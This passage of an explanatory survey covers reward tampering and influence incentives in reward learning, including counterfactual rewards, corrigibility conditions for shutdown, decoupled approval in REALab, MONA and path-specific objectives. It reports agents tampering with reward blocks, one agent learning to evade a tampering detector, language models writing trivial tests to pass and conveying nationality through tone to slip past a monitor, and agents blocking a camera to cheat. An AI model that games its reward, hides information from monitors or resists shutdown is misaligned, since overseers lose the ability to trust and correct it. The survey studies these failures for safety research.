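The second agent in the career grid used another construction, the counterfactual reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. But if it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope does not change the agent's goal.

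The same idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a fixed safe policy π, and the probability of each reward function in environment μ becomes

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ).

This is the probability that the original process would have taught R if the agent had followed π. The agent can act differently, but its actions no longer affect which function scores them. Path-specific objectives use the same method for other parts of the world.

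In the grid of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy that walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and can then go to the diamond without visiting the user. The only incentive it may have to change its actual reward function is to make that function a better guide to the one the safe policy would have produced.

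### What designers have to get right

A direct learner depends heavily on the likelihood, which its designers have to supply. The learner cannot correct the likelihood from experience because it never observes θ or its true reward. Designers often assume that people are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they usually choose good actions and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that this assumption does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. If a robot frightens its owner into saying "yes", the answer may count as an ordinary choice under this likelihood. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a related error, in which people give feedback on a situation they can only partly see.

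*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a sign error in the agent's representation of the reward can make it ignore an instruction to shut down. The paper expects other modelling errors to have similar effects, and notes that a system protected against some of them remains exposed to the rest. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this type will follow shutdown requests under four conditions:

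- It has worked out the hidden variable from its observations.
- It is able to bring about the shutdown.
- The human never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
- Apart from the hidden variable, it sees everything the human sees.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are hard to meet. The agent must already have learned what it was supposed to learn, and the human must never raise a false alarm.

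The counterfactual method doesn't require a specified likelihood if the agent can learn how people make corrections and if people would make them the same way under the safe policy. But it can also miss a correction. For example, the safe policy might keep a cleaning robot in the hall, while the real robot starts scrubbing an oil painting and its owner shouts at it to stop. Nobody would have given that order to a robot standing in the hall, so the order may not count. A direct learner can also ignore a sound correction if a faulty likelihood makes the correction look uninformative.

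Everitt and colleagues suggest a safeguard in case an agent ignores corrections. The agent plans for what it may learn but ignores the possibility that the user will replace the learning process, so it has no incentive to prevent the replacement. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch to a process that always returns the present reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary current-reward agent.

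According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle everything in advance. In the career example, this includes defining "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent cannot satisfy the definitions in some unintended way.

Neither construction removes the incentive to obtain information. That incentive is mostly welcome because it makes the agent ask questions, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might also interrogate a user by force. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds subtler problems when each side knows things that the other does not. An assistant may hide information from a person to learn their preferences from how they react. It has no such reason if the person plays optimally or has a separate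 channel for stating preferences. An assistant may also hide details to help a person who makes more mistakes when shown everything, though many people would object to this.

Computation is also an obstacle. When researchers convert the game between human and robot into a planning problem for a single agent, each move has to specify what the human would do for every possible value of θ. With five human actions and ten values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses the fact that the human knows θ to remove this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted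 them as teaching.

Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent will ignore future learning if it takes the shortcut of estimating θ from the data so far and scoring every plan by that estimate. Such an agent would no longer go out of its way to visit the user.

### When the user's beliefs and values can move

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human's reward parameter, θ, never changes. But people change their minds, and a dynamic-reward MDP allows for this. An agent's questions, arguments and results can all influence how they change.

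Belief tampering occurs when an agent changes its trainers' beliefs in ways that its designers did not intend. The agent can do this without editing any program or falsifying any feedback, because the trainers sincerely report what they now think.

If each step's reward depends on what the user values at that step, direct learning no longer removes the incentive to tamper. The agent's first action can now affect the second reward by changing the user's values at the second step, Θ*₂, which adds the path A₁ → Θ*₂ → R₂ to the diagram. In the grid, a direct learner that talked the user into valuing rocks as well as diamonds would raise its best possible reward from 1 point per step to 3, even though its estimate of what the user wants would be accurate at every step.

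If the reward were tied to the user's original values, the agent could not increase it by changing what the user wants, just as it cannot with a frozen model of the user. Changing the user would only make them a poorer source of information about their original values. But the agent would also disregard any change of mind the user had for good reasons.

A counterfactual reward function also closes the path, because the agent cannot affect what the user would have come to want under the safe policy. But predicting this is difficult. The agent needs a model of how people's beliefs develop, and collecting data on how manipulation changes people may require manipulating them. Choosing a safe policy is also harder with real people. The user in the grid gives the same correction every time, but a real person's answers can depend on the wording of the questions. If designers had a set of questions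 they trusted, they could ask them before switching the agent on, as with the envelope written an hour ago, but they could not then learn from later events.

A current-reward agent's incentive to influence its training depends on whether it plans for changes to its reward function. For example, suppose a gardening robot's owner rewards it for killing weeds, but would change its instructions if she knew that the weedkiller harmed bees. If the robot plans for that change, it has an incentive to hide the dead bees or persuade her that the weedkiller is harmless. A robot that ignores the change has no incentive to influence her beliefs, though it may still do so by accident.

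Developers can also make sure that a person's feedback never trains the agent that influenced them. They collect people's judgements of one agent, use them to train a new agent from scratch, and repeat. An agent then gains nothing by changing its judges, because any benefit goes to its successor, as in context swapping. This approach doesn't suit methods in which a person and an agent respond to each other at every step. Changes in the judges' beliefs also still affect the successor's reward, and an outer loop could bring the incentive back.

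Another proposal is that people read a short summary of how an argument is meant to change their minds before deciding whether to hear it. This relies on the summary being less persuasive than the argument. It also relies on the writer of the summary, which could be another model with its own incentives.

### Several agents and several teachers

An agent that cannot steer its own lesson may still gain by interfering with another agent's. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagine two teams that make vaccines, each consisting of a person and an AI assistant. The people say which of two types they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. Each team's reward is

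θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type and θ is the strength of that team's preference for the first. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The person on the other team does best to give in and withhold honest feedback, so their assistant does not learn what they want.

Ward and colleagues propose giving assistants a "shared value prior", the assumption that different people's values of θ are close together. In the vaccine game, a difference of less than 1/18 is small enough for this to work. Fifty of each type are worth 50 points to anybody, while 90 of a person's preferred type are worth more than 50 only if the strength of that preference is above 5/9. If two people prefer different types, their values of θ lie on either side of 1/2 and within 1/18 of each other, so neither preference can be as strong as 5/9, and both people are better off with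 50 of each. The other person's honest answer therefore gives the threatening assistant useful information about its own reward, and in this example the assistant does better by using that information than by making the threat.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Ward's post about the work that this is a temporary solution at best, because an assistant that has learned all it can about its reward no longer needs honest answers. Ward and colleagues also list this drawback, and add that people's values may not be similar and that an assistant might interrogate the other team's human for more information. Another commenter pointed out that an assistant with many people to learn from could listen to some and manipulate the rest.

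Manipulation also damages the data that direct learning needs. Ward's informal version of the paper considers a manipulator that can make people behave in any way it likes and does not care which person behaves in which way. It proves that an observer can then learn nothing about those people's preferences from their behavior. The observer faces the same problem if nobody has manipulated them but it cannot rule out manipulation. In practice the loss may be smaller, because few manipulators have complete control.

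Some agents can influence one another's rewards without going through a person. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) gives each agent a learned function for rewarding the others and finds that cooperation can emerge. The paper leaves open how to stop an agent from using this function to exploit others and suggests drawing on research into reward tampering.

When several people train one system, the trainers themselves may manipulate the result by exaggerating their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this concern about the people who label data for language models. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about strategic voting, to people who teach an assistant by demonstration. They have reason to demonstrate strategically when a demonstration has little effect apart from what it teaches.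 Honest teaching is easier to secure when the demonstrated actions have large enough consequences of their own, because misleading the assistant then means taking actions with worse results for the teacher.

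## Training on approval of single actions

An agent can benefit from influencing its later rewards only if training credits its present action with them. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, which makes the user easier to satisfy. If training maximises the user's total satisfaction over a year, it credits the introduction of the games with every satisfied day that follows. If training rewards each action only with somebody's judgement of that action, those later days add nothing to the reward for introducing the games.

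Researchers call such a judgement approval. The judge has to consider an action's later effects, because an agent with a one-step horizon does not. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a myopic agent has no reason to step towards a distant diamond unless somebody who can see where the step leads approves of it. Direct learning needs a model of how people's feedback relates to what they want, whereas training on approval needs a judge who already knows which actions are good.

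An agent with a one-step horizon can still gain by corrupting the feedback on its current action, because that feedback usually arrives after the action. For example, a robot that presses a button adding 10 points to its score benefits immediately, however short its horizon.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, deal with this by separating the action the agent carries out from the action it asks about. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

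1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy π and carries it out, which leads to state s′.
2. Independently, it draws a second action k from the same policy and asks a supervisor about k.
3. The supervisor's approval of k is δ(s, k), but the agent receives a possibly corrupted score d̃.
4. Training changes the policy's parameters θ by α d̃ ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s), where α sets the size of the change. The higher the score, the more likely k becomes.

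Ordinary approval training is the same algorithm with k = a, so an action that inflates its own score becomes more likely. To show that decoupling prevents this, Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the question was:

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_{s′}.

The amount c_{s′} depends on the state that the agent's action produced, but not on k. Leaving out α, the expected update is

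E[d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two averages because the agent drew a and k independently. The second of those averages is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the first term remains, which is the update that uncorrupted approval would have produced. Corruption adds noise to individual updates but does not bias them in any direction.

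In the paper's two-action example, the supervisor gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. Under ordinary approval, tampering scores 10 and honest work scores 1. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time receives an average of 1 + 5 = 6 for questions about honest work and 0 + 5 = 5 for questions about tampering. The average for honest work is one point higher however often the agent tampers.

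Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only on questions about themselves. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the score for tampering and nothing to the score for honest work. An agent that tampers with probability p receives an average of 10p for questions about tampering, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 10 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could still hold if such actions are rare enough, but have not proved it. Persuasion could easily be self-aggrandizing, because an assistant that argues for a course of action mainly changes people's opinion of that course.

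Independent draws are not always enough either. In a version of the algorithm based on Q-learning, the agent often asks about tampering during the same periods of training in which it often tampers, so the inflated scores accumulate on that question. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. They ran the two-action example 100 times with random starting values. The agent favoured honest work more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and no runs with ordinary approval.

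### Tampering in REALab

In REALab, the positions of movable blocks encode the reward. Researchers can compare the true feedback, which the supervising program wrote, with the observed feedback, which the agent read. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the two ever differed by more than 10.

In the main task, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room, and an apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent scores highest by collecting the small ones first. Approval came from a neural network that had learned the task in a version of the world where the agent could not tamper with its rewards. This network did not penalise tampering, since real supervisors may not recognise it.

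| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

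The agent in the last row could gain nothing from the blocks, so its 6 percent is the rate at which an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient disturbed them no more often. Much of the improvement came from the one-step horizon, since even ordinary approval led to far less tampering than standard training. Agents trained with ordinary approval did not seek out blocks, but when they came across one while gathering apples, they threw it to raise their score and then went back to the apples.

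Corruption in REALab does not fit the additive assumption exactly, so the method worked here despite some violation of it. But each result averages only two training runs, and the approval came from a network that had already mastered the task. In a second task, ordinary approval led to tampering in only 1 percent of episodes, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to a supervisor that did penalise tampering. Decoupling matters most when the supervisor overlooks tampering and opportunities to tamper lie on the agent's path.

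### Why the detector failed

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate passed 50 percent. On a separate standard agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering. It also reduced accidental tampering from 6 to 2 percent when the agent's rewards were out of reach.

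An agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it. It spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, rather than moving one block a long way. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes. The detector had learned to recognize tampering by agents that had no reason to hide it, whereas this agent was penalized when detected. Its overall tampering rate was not clearly lower than the standard agent's, given how much standard agents varied between runs.

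If a detector stops raising alarms, a developer might wrongly conclude that the tampering has stopped. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with an algorithm that does not reward undetected tampering. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished system, which does not train the system to evade the detector.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the one-step horizon to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

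r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent takes two or more steps that together earn a high return but would not do so separately. For example, an agent might block a camera and then cheat unobserved. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so the agent learns to do it only if training credits that step with the later reward or the overseer sees a good reason for it. The overseer does not have to recognise the trick, as long as blocking the camera does not look useful.

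They prove this as a theorem about control incentives. Let s_i be the state that action a_i produces, r_i the reward at that step and T the last step. When an ordinary agent chooses a_i, it has a control incentive on every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T. A MONA agent has control incentives only on s_i and the two parts of its current reward, r^I_i and r^A_i. The proof uses the graphical test for control incentives. Later states and rewards still depend on a_i, but no path leads from them to anything the MONA agent is optimising when it chooses a_i.

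The agent has an incentive to influence r^A_i, so it still gains by making the overseer overrate its current action. In REALab, the agents trained on ordinary approval also had a one-step horizon, and they tampered whenever a block was within reach. MONA by itself does not provide the protection of decoupling.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged,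 while the MONA agent's code sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the programming experiment, Gemini already solved the problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this artificial starting point affected what the model explored and learned.

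In the second setting, the same model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only the summaries. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

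MONA agents reached roughly that score, and ordinary agents exceeded it. Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor could not tell them apart. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, one agent wrote a summary praising the low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, to English, the agent warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but did not affect the MONA agents' scores.

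In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed. The monitor therefore had little effect, and the difference between the methods came from the horizon.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The overseer's approval came from the value function of a policy that follows the intended behavior of pushing in one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that the original researchers released.

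| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath's figures confirm the published contrast but do not come from new training runs. In the original experiments, the agent cheated again when the horizon was lengthened. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without cheating, but designers will rarely know how many steps a trick takes. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, and the agent learned the intended behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

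### Judging the process

The same argument supports process-based feedback, given on each step of a system's work, over outcome-based feedback, given only on the result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model trained on the correctness of its final answers got 23.5 percent of them wrong, and one trained on worked solutions got 22.3 percent wrong. Among correct answers, however, 19.8 percent of the first model's contained a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 11.4 percent of the second's. Annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the comparison of reasoning errors is rough.

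In one correct answer, the outcome-trained model's reasoning included the claim that there are "2 days in a day". Its training would not have penalized this error, because the final number was right.

None of these models could tamper with anything, so the experiment did not test the argued link to tampering. If users rate each action separately, an action that changes what they later want is not rated higher for doing so, although the change can still happen as a side effect. Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, because its scores cannot depend directly on outcomes. Penalizing tampering would require detecting it, and they ask how anyone would determine that a system had influenced its users' preferences.

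Judging each step is not enough if training passes later rewards back to earlier steps. In the loan experiment, the monitor judged every summary the ordinary agents wrote, just as it did for the MONA agents. But the ordinary agents learned to write summaries that satisfied the monitor and also set up a high score for the decision. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that process-based feedback also needs a short horizon, because otherwise it can teach an agent to make a bad process look good.

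### The limits of the overseer's foresight

An agent that learns from approval can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return an expert could expect from the next state onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The agent can pick the best next step in every state, including steps the expert would not have thought of. If the approval reflects the best possible continuation, MONA finds an optimal policy.

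An agent trained with MONA cannot reliably learn a plan whose early steps look bad to the overseer. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Ruling out such moves has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is faulty, a plan the overseer cannot understand may be brilliant or may exploit the fault, and MONA gives up both kinds of plan. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and advised better monitoring instead.

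Farquhar and colleagues point out that rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user is a special case of MONA, with the model as overseer and no immediate reward. The model predicts only what the original user would click on. A human overseer could also withhold approval from posts that would change the user for the worse, but would need to predict those changes and decide which are bad.

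### Tricks that fit into one step

MONA does not protect against tricks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could look up the expected outputs in the tests and write code that returned them one by one, without solving the problem. A chatbot can also flatter or mislead a user within a single message, as the models trained on user ratings did.

Designers can make the steps smaller, so that less can happen between one judgement and the next. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Smaller steps require more judgements and leave more of the planning to the overseer. A highly capable agent might do serious harm even in a small step, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be to prevent this.

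Longer tricks can still happen after the incentive for them is removed. An action may earn approval for a good reason and also happen to set up a trick that the agent can finish in one more step. A language model may also bring habits from earlier training, as METR suspects of o3, and carry out a trick that its present training does not reward.

### Approval learned from outcomes

The theorem assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what an action leads to before judging it, the diagram gains the path a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → r^A_i, which creates a control incentive on the later state.

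Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment. Instead of using the monitor's judgement of each summary, they had a fixed copy of the model read the summary and make a decision, then used the score of that decision. The agent had a one-step horizon and could not coordinate with its later self, but it still learned to convey nationality through tone because the fixed copy responded to tone.

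The paper orders the ways of producing approval by how much each depends on real outcomes. The safest overseer approves only of steps that would help if the overseer had to finish the task itself. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues, and the paper's main experiments imitate this approach. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer that depends most on outcomes carries out the whole task in the real world and gives the final reward as its approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

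People also learn from outcomes. An overseer who notices that certain summaries tend to precede good decisions may start to approve such summaries without knowing why they work. An outer loop that selects agents by their results would have a similar effect.

Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, which is plausible, since the agent had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments used about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating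 is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's classifiers also needed examples of cheating to learn from, whereas MONA is meant to prevent tricks that nobody has recognised yet.

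## Path-specific objectives, which leave out effects through delicate states

MONA removes an agent's incentive to control anything beyond its current step, including a user's opinions and the diamonds it is supposed to fetch. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues are more selective. They let an agent plan as far ahead as its designers like, but exclude from its score any effect an action has through a delicate state, such as a user's tastes or the program that computes the reward.

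### Cutting the arrows

Designers first divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and everything else, S, which Farquhar and colleagues call the robust state. For a recommender, Z might be users' interests and S how often they visit. In the causal influence diagram, S and Z can affect each other and the reward, and the agent's action can affect all three. An action can therefore earn a later reward through S alone or through Z.

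The designers then remove two kinds of arrow, at the present step t and at every later one:

- A_t → Z_{t+1}, the direct effect of the action on the delicate state
- S_t → Z_{t+1}, the effect of the rest of the world on the delicate state

Without the second cut, the agent could still influence Z indirectly, through S. For example, a recommender might get a user to visit every day, which changes S, and the daily visits might then narrow the user's tastes.

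The arrows out of Z stay, so users' tastes still affect their clicks and the agent still has to find out what people like. Cutting those arrows instead would also remove the incentive to change tastes, but it would leave the agent no reason to cater to them.

After the cuts, no directed path leads from the action to any later Z, so by the graphical test the agent can have no control incentive on Z, whatever numerical values the diagram is given. In the real world, posts still change users through the effects that the cut arrows represented. The cut diagram describes the objective used in training, and an agent that is optimal for that objective can have only the incentives that the diagram allows.

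### What the agent maximises

An agent that plans ahead still needs some value for Z, since tastes affect clicks. The objective uses the value that Z would have had if the agent had taken a default action ā. The score of an action a is

E[U_{π, a, Z_ā}] − E[U_{π, ā}],

where U is the total reward, π is the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps, and Z_ā is the course the delicate state would take after the default action. The second term is the same for every a, so it does not affect which action scores highest.

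The formula adapts Judea Pearl's path-specific effects, which measure how much of a cause's effect passes through chosen causal paths. It resembles the definition of a control incentive in that both give one variable the value it would have had under a different decision.

In the earlier example, political posts agitate the user and apolitical posts leave them calm. If an agitated user would click on only 4 apolitical posts, the first term of the formula depends on the default as follows.

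| Posts shown | Ordinary reward | Score if the default is apolitical (calm user) | Score if the default is political (agitated user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Apolitical | 6 | 6 | 4 |

With the apolitical default, the system shows apolitical posts. With the political default, it shows political posts, which agitate the user. The system gains nothing from this agitation, because the score assumes an agitated user either way. Any default removes the control incentive, but a bad one can still lead to the behaviour designers wanted to avoid.

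### Three ways to choose the default

Designers have to estimate how Z would develop over many steps, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it.

| Baseline | Value used for Z | What designers need | Version used for the simulated recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What Z would become under a trusted default policy | A simulation good enough to run that policy forward | Tastes after random recommendations |
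| State baseline | What a rule for the natural course of Z predicts | Knowledge of how Z usually develops | Each user's favourite topic slowly gains appeal |
| Fixed state | Z as it was when recorded | A record of Z, and reason to expect little change | Users' initial tastes |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two useful approximations. In a simulator, designers can score an action under a policy baseline with two runs. In the first, the agent follows the default policy and the simulator records the value of Z at each step. The second starts from the same point with the same random numbers, but the agent takes the action being scored, and the simulator sets Z to its recorded value at each step.

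The estimate must not depend on anything the present action affects, because the incentive would then return. If designers estimated Z from what happens under the agent's own policy, they would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning again. The estimate should also not depend on the policy the agent is still learning, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

### The person on the path

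Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is so slow that the agent gets only a small reward. On the short route, a person is standing next to a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
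| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. A path-specific agent with a fixed-state baseline scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way is then worth 0 whether or not the agent barges first, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

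The researchers judge the results with an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging. Designers could easily write that penalty here, but the example represents cases in which they could not.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Return by the path-specific objective | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
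| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes barges by accident. At its next decision the person is already in the river, so the baseline now places them there and the short way is worth 10. The agent benefits from the accident but would never plan one. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the three, the last row's ordinary and oracle returns come to about 1.30 and 0.92, close to the reported figures. By the same calculation, an agent that took the long way even after an accident would have an oracle return of about 0.63.

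The payoffs could also lead the agent to barge. Barging and then taking the long way scores 1 as well, because the objective leaves out the fall and there is no penalty for a wasted step. If the agent broke this tie by barging, it would find the person in the river at its next decision and take the short way instead. Even a tiny penalty for delay would prevent this, but the agent would then be sparing the person only to save time.

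### No reason to protect the delicate state

An agent with no reason to change Z differs from one that tries to keep Z as it is. Suppose the person on the path decides to go home. An agent rewarded for keeping people where they are would have a reason to stop them, just as a recommender rewarded for keeping a user's tastes constant would have a reason to steer the user away from a new hobby. A path-specific agent would adapt to the clear path or the new hobby.

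The same indifference gives the agent no reason to prevent harm. It would not warn the person that the riverbank was slippery unless something else in its reward gave it a reason.

A path-specific objective can even make an agent behave worse than an ordinary one with the same horizon. In the earlier example, clickbait gains 3 clicks now but loses 4 on the next visit because it disillusions the user, so an ordinary agent that looks two visits ahead avoids it. If designers classify disillusionment as part of the delicate state, a path-specific agent with a fixed-state baseline ignores the 4 lost clicks and chooses clickbait.

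Market prices, another delicate state, raise a similar problem. A trading program scored as if its orders had no effect on the price would have no incentive to manipulate the market. But it might place orders that are far too large, because it would ignore how they worsen the price it pays.

### The simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated recommender of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. They ran each experiment for 2,000 steps with 20 copies of the environment, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate.

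The outer loop of population-based training used the path-specific score instead of the ordinary one. It ranked recommenders by how well they would have done if their users still had their baseline tastes, rather than by how well they did with users whose tastes they had already changed, so a recommender could no longer rise in the ranking by making its users more predictable.

All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, users' loyalty changed about as fast, and training time increased by less than 15 percent. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and so increased the drift.

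In this simulation, none of the methods stopped users' interests from drifting, and even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive to change users' interests therefore solved only part of the problem.

The researchers knew the exact rules by which their simulated users would change, but a company would have to estimate how real people change. Encouragingly, the fixed-state baseline, which needs no model of how tastes develop, did almost as well as the policy baseline. But less drift is only a rough measure of success. Farquhar and colleagues could not calculate an oracle return for the recommender because they did not claim to know how users' preferences ought to develop.

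### Earlier methods as special cases

Several of the methods in earlier sections turn out to be path-specific objectives with particular defaults. The table follows Farquhar and colleagues' classification.

| Method | Delicate state | Default | Difference from the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward optimisation | The reward function | Fixed state: the present reward function | Concerned only with reward tampering |
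| Frozen model of the user | The user's preferences | Fixed state: the original preferences | Uses a separately trained model in place of the user |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function being learned | Policy baseline: a safe policy | Assumes that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the feedback | Policy baseline: a second draw from the agent's own policy | The default changes as the agent learns |
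| Context swapping | Not separated from the rest of the state | Roughly a policy baseline, taken from parallel copies of the environment | The copies drift apart, and each learner eventually returns to its own |

Armstrong and colleagues' requirement that an agent should not influence how it learns its reward function belongs with the third row. Decoupled approval fits less neatly because its default comes from the policy the agent is still learning. Farquhar and colleagues advise against such a default, so decoupled approval has to rely on its own proof about the expected update.

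The comparison helps to explain some known failures. Context swapping weakens a learner's incentive but does not remove it, because the learner returns after a fixed number of steps to an environment it has already influenced. A frozen model of the user goes out of date because it holds the user's state fixed. A designer could replace it with a state baseline that lets tastes develop at a natural pace. The classification also shows that all these methods need the delicate state to be stable, which Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged.

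Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed in 2016 that an agent could maximise a quantity while ignoring its influence through some channel. Her proposal mostly concerned single decisions. *Human Control* analyses a version in which the delicate state is a person's instruction H, where H = 1 means "carry on" and H = 0 means "shut down". The agent maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)],

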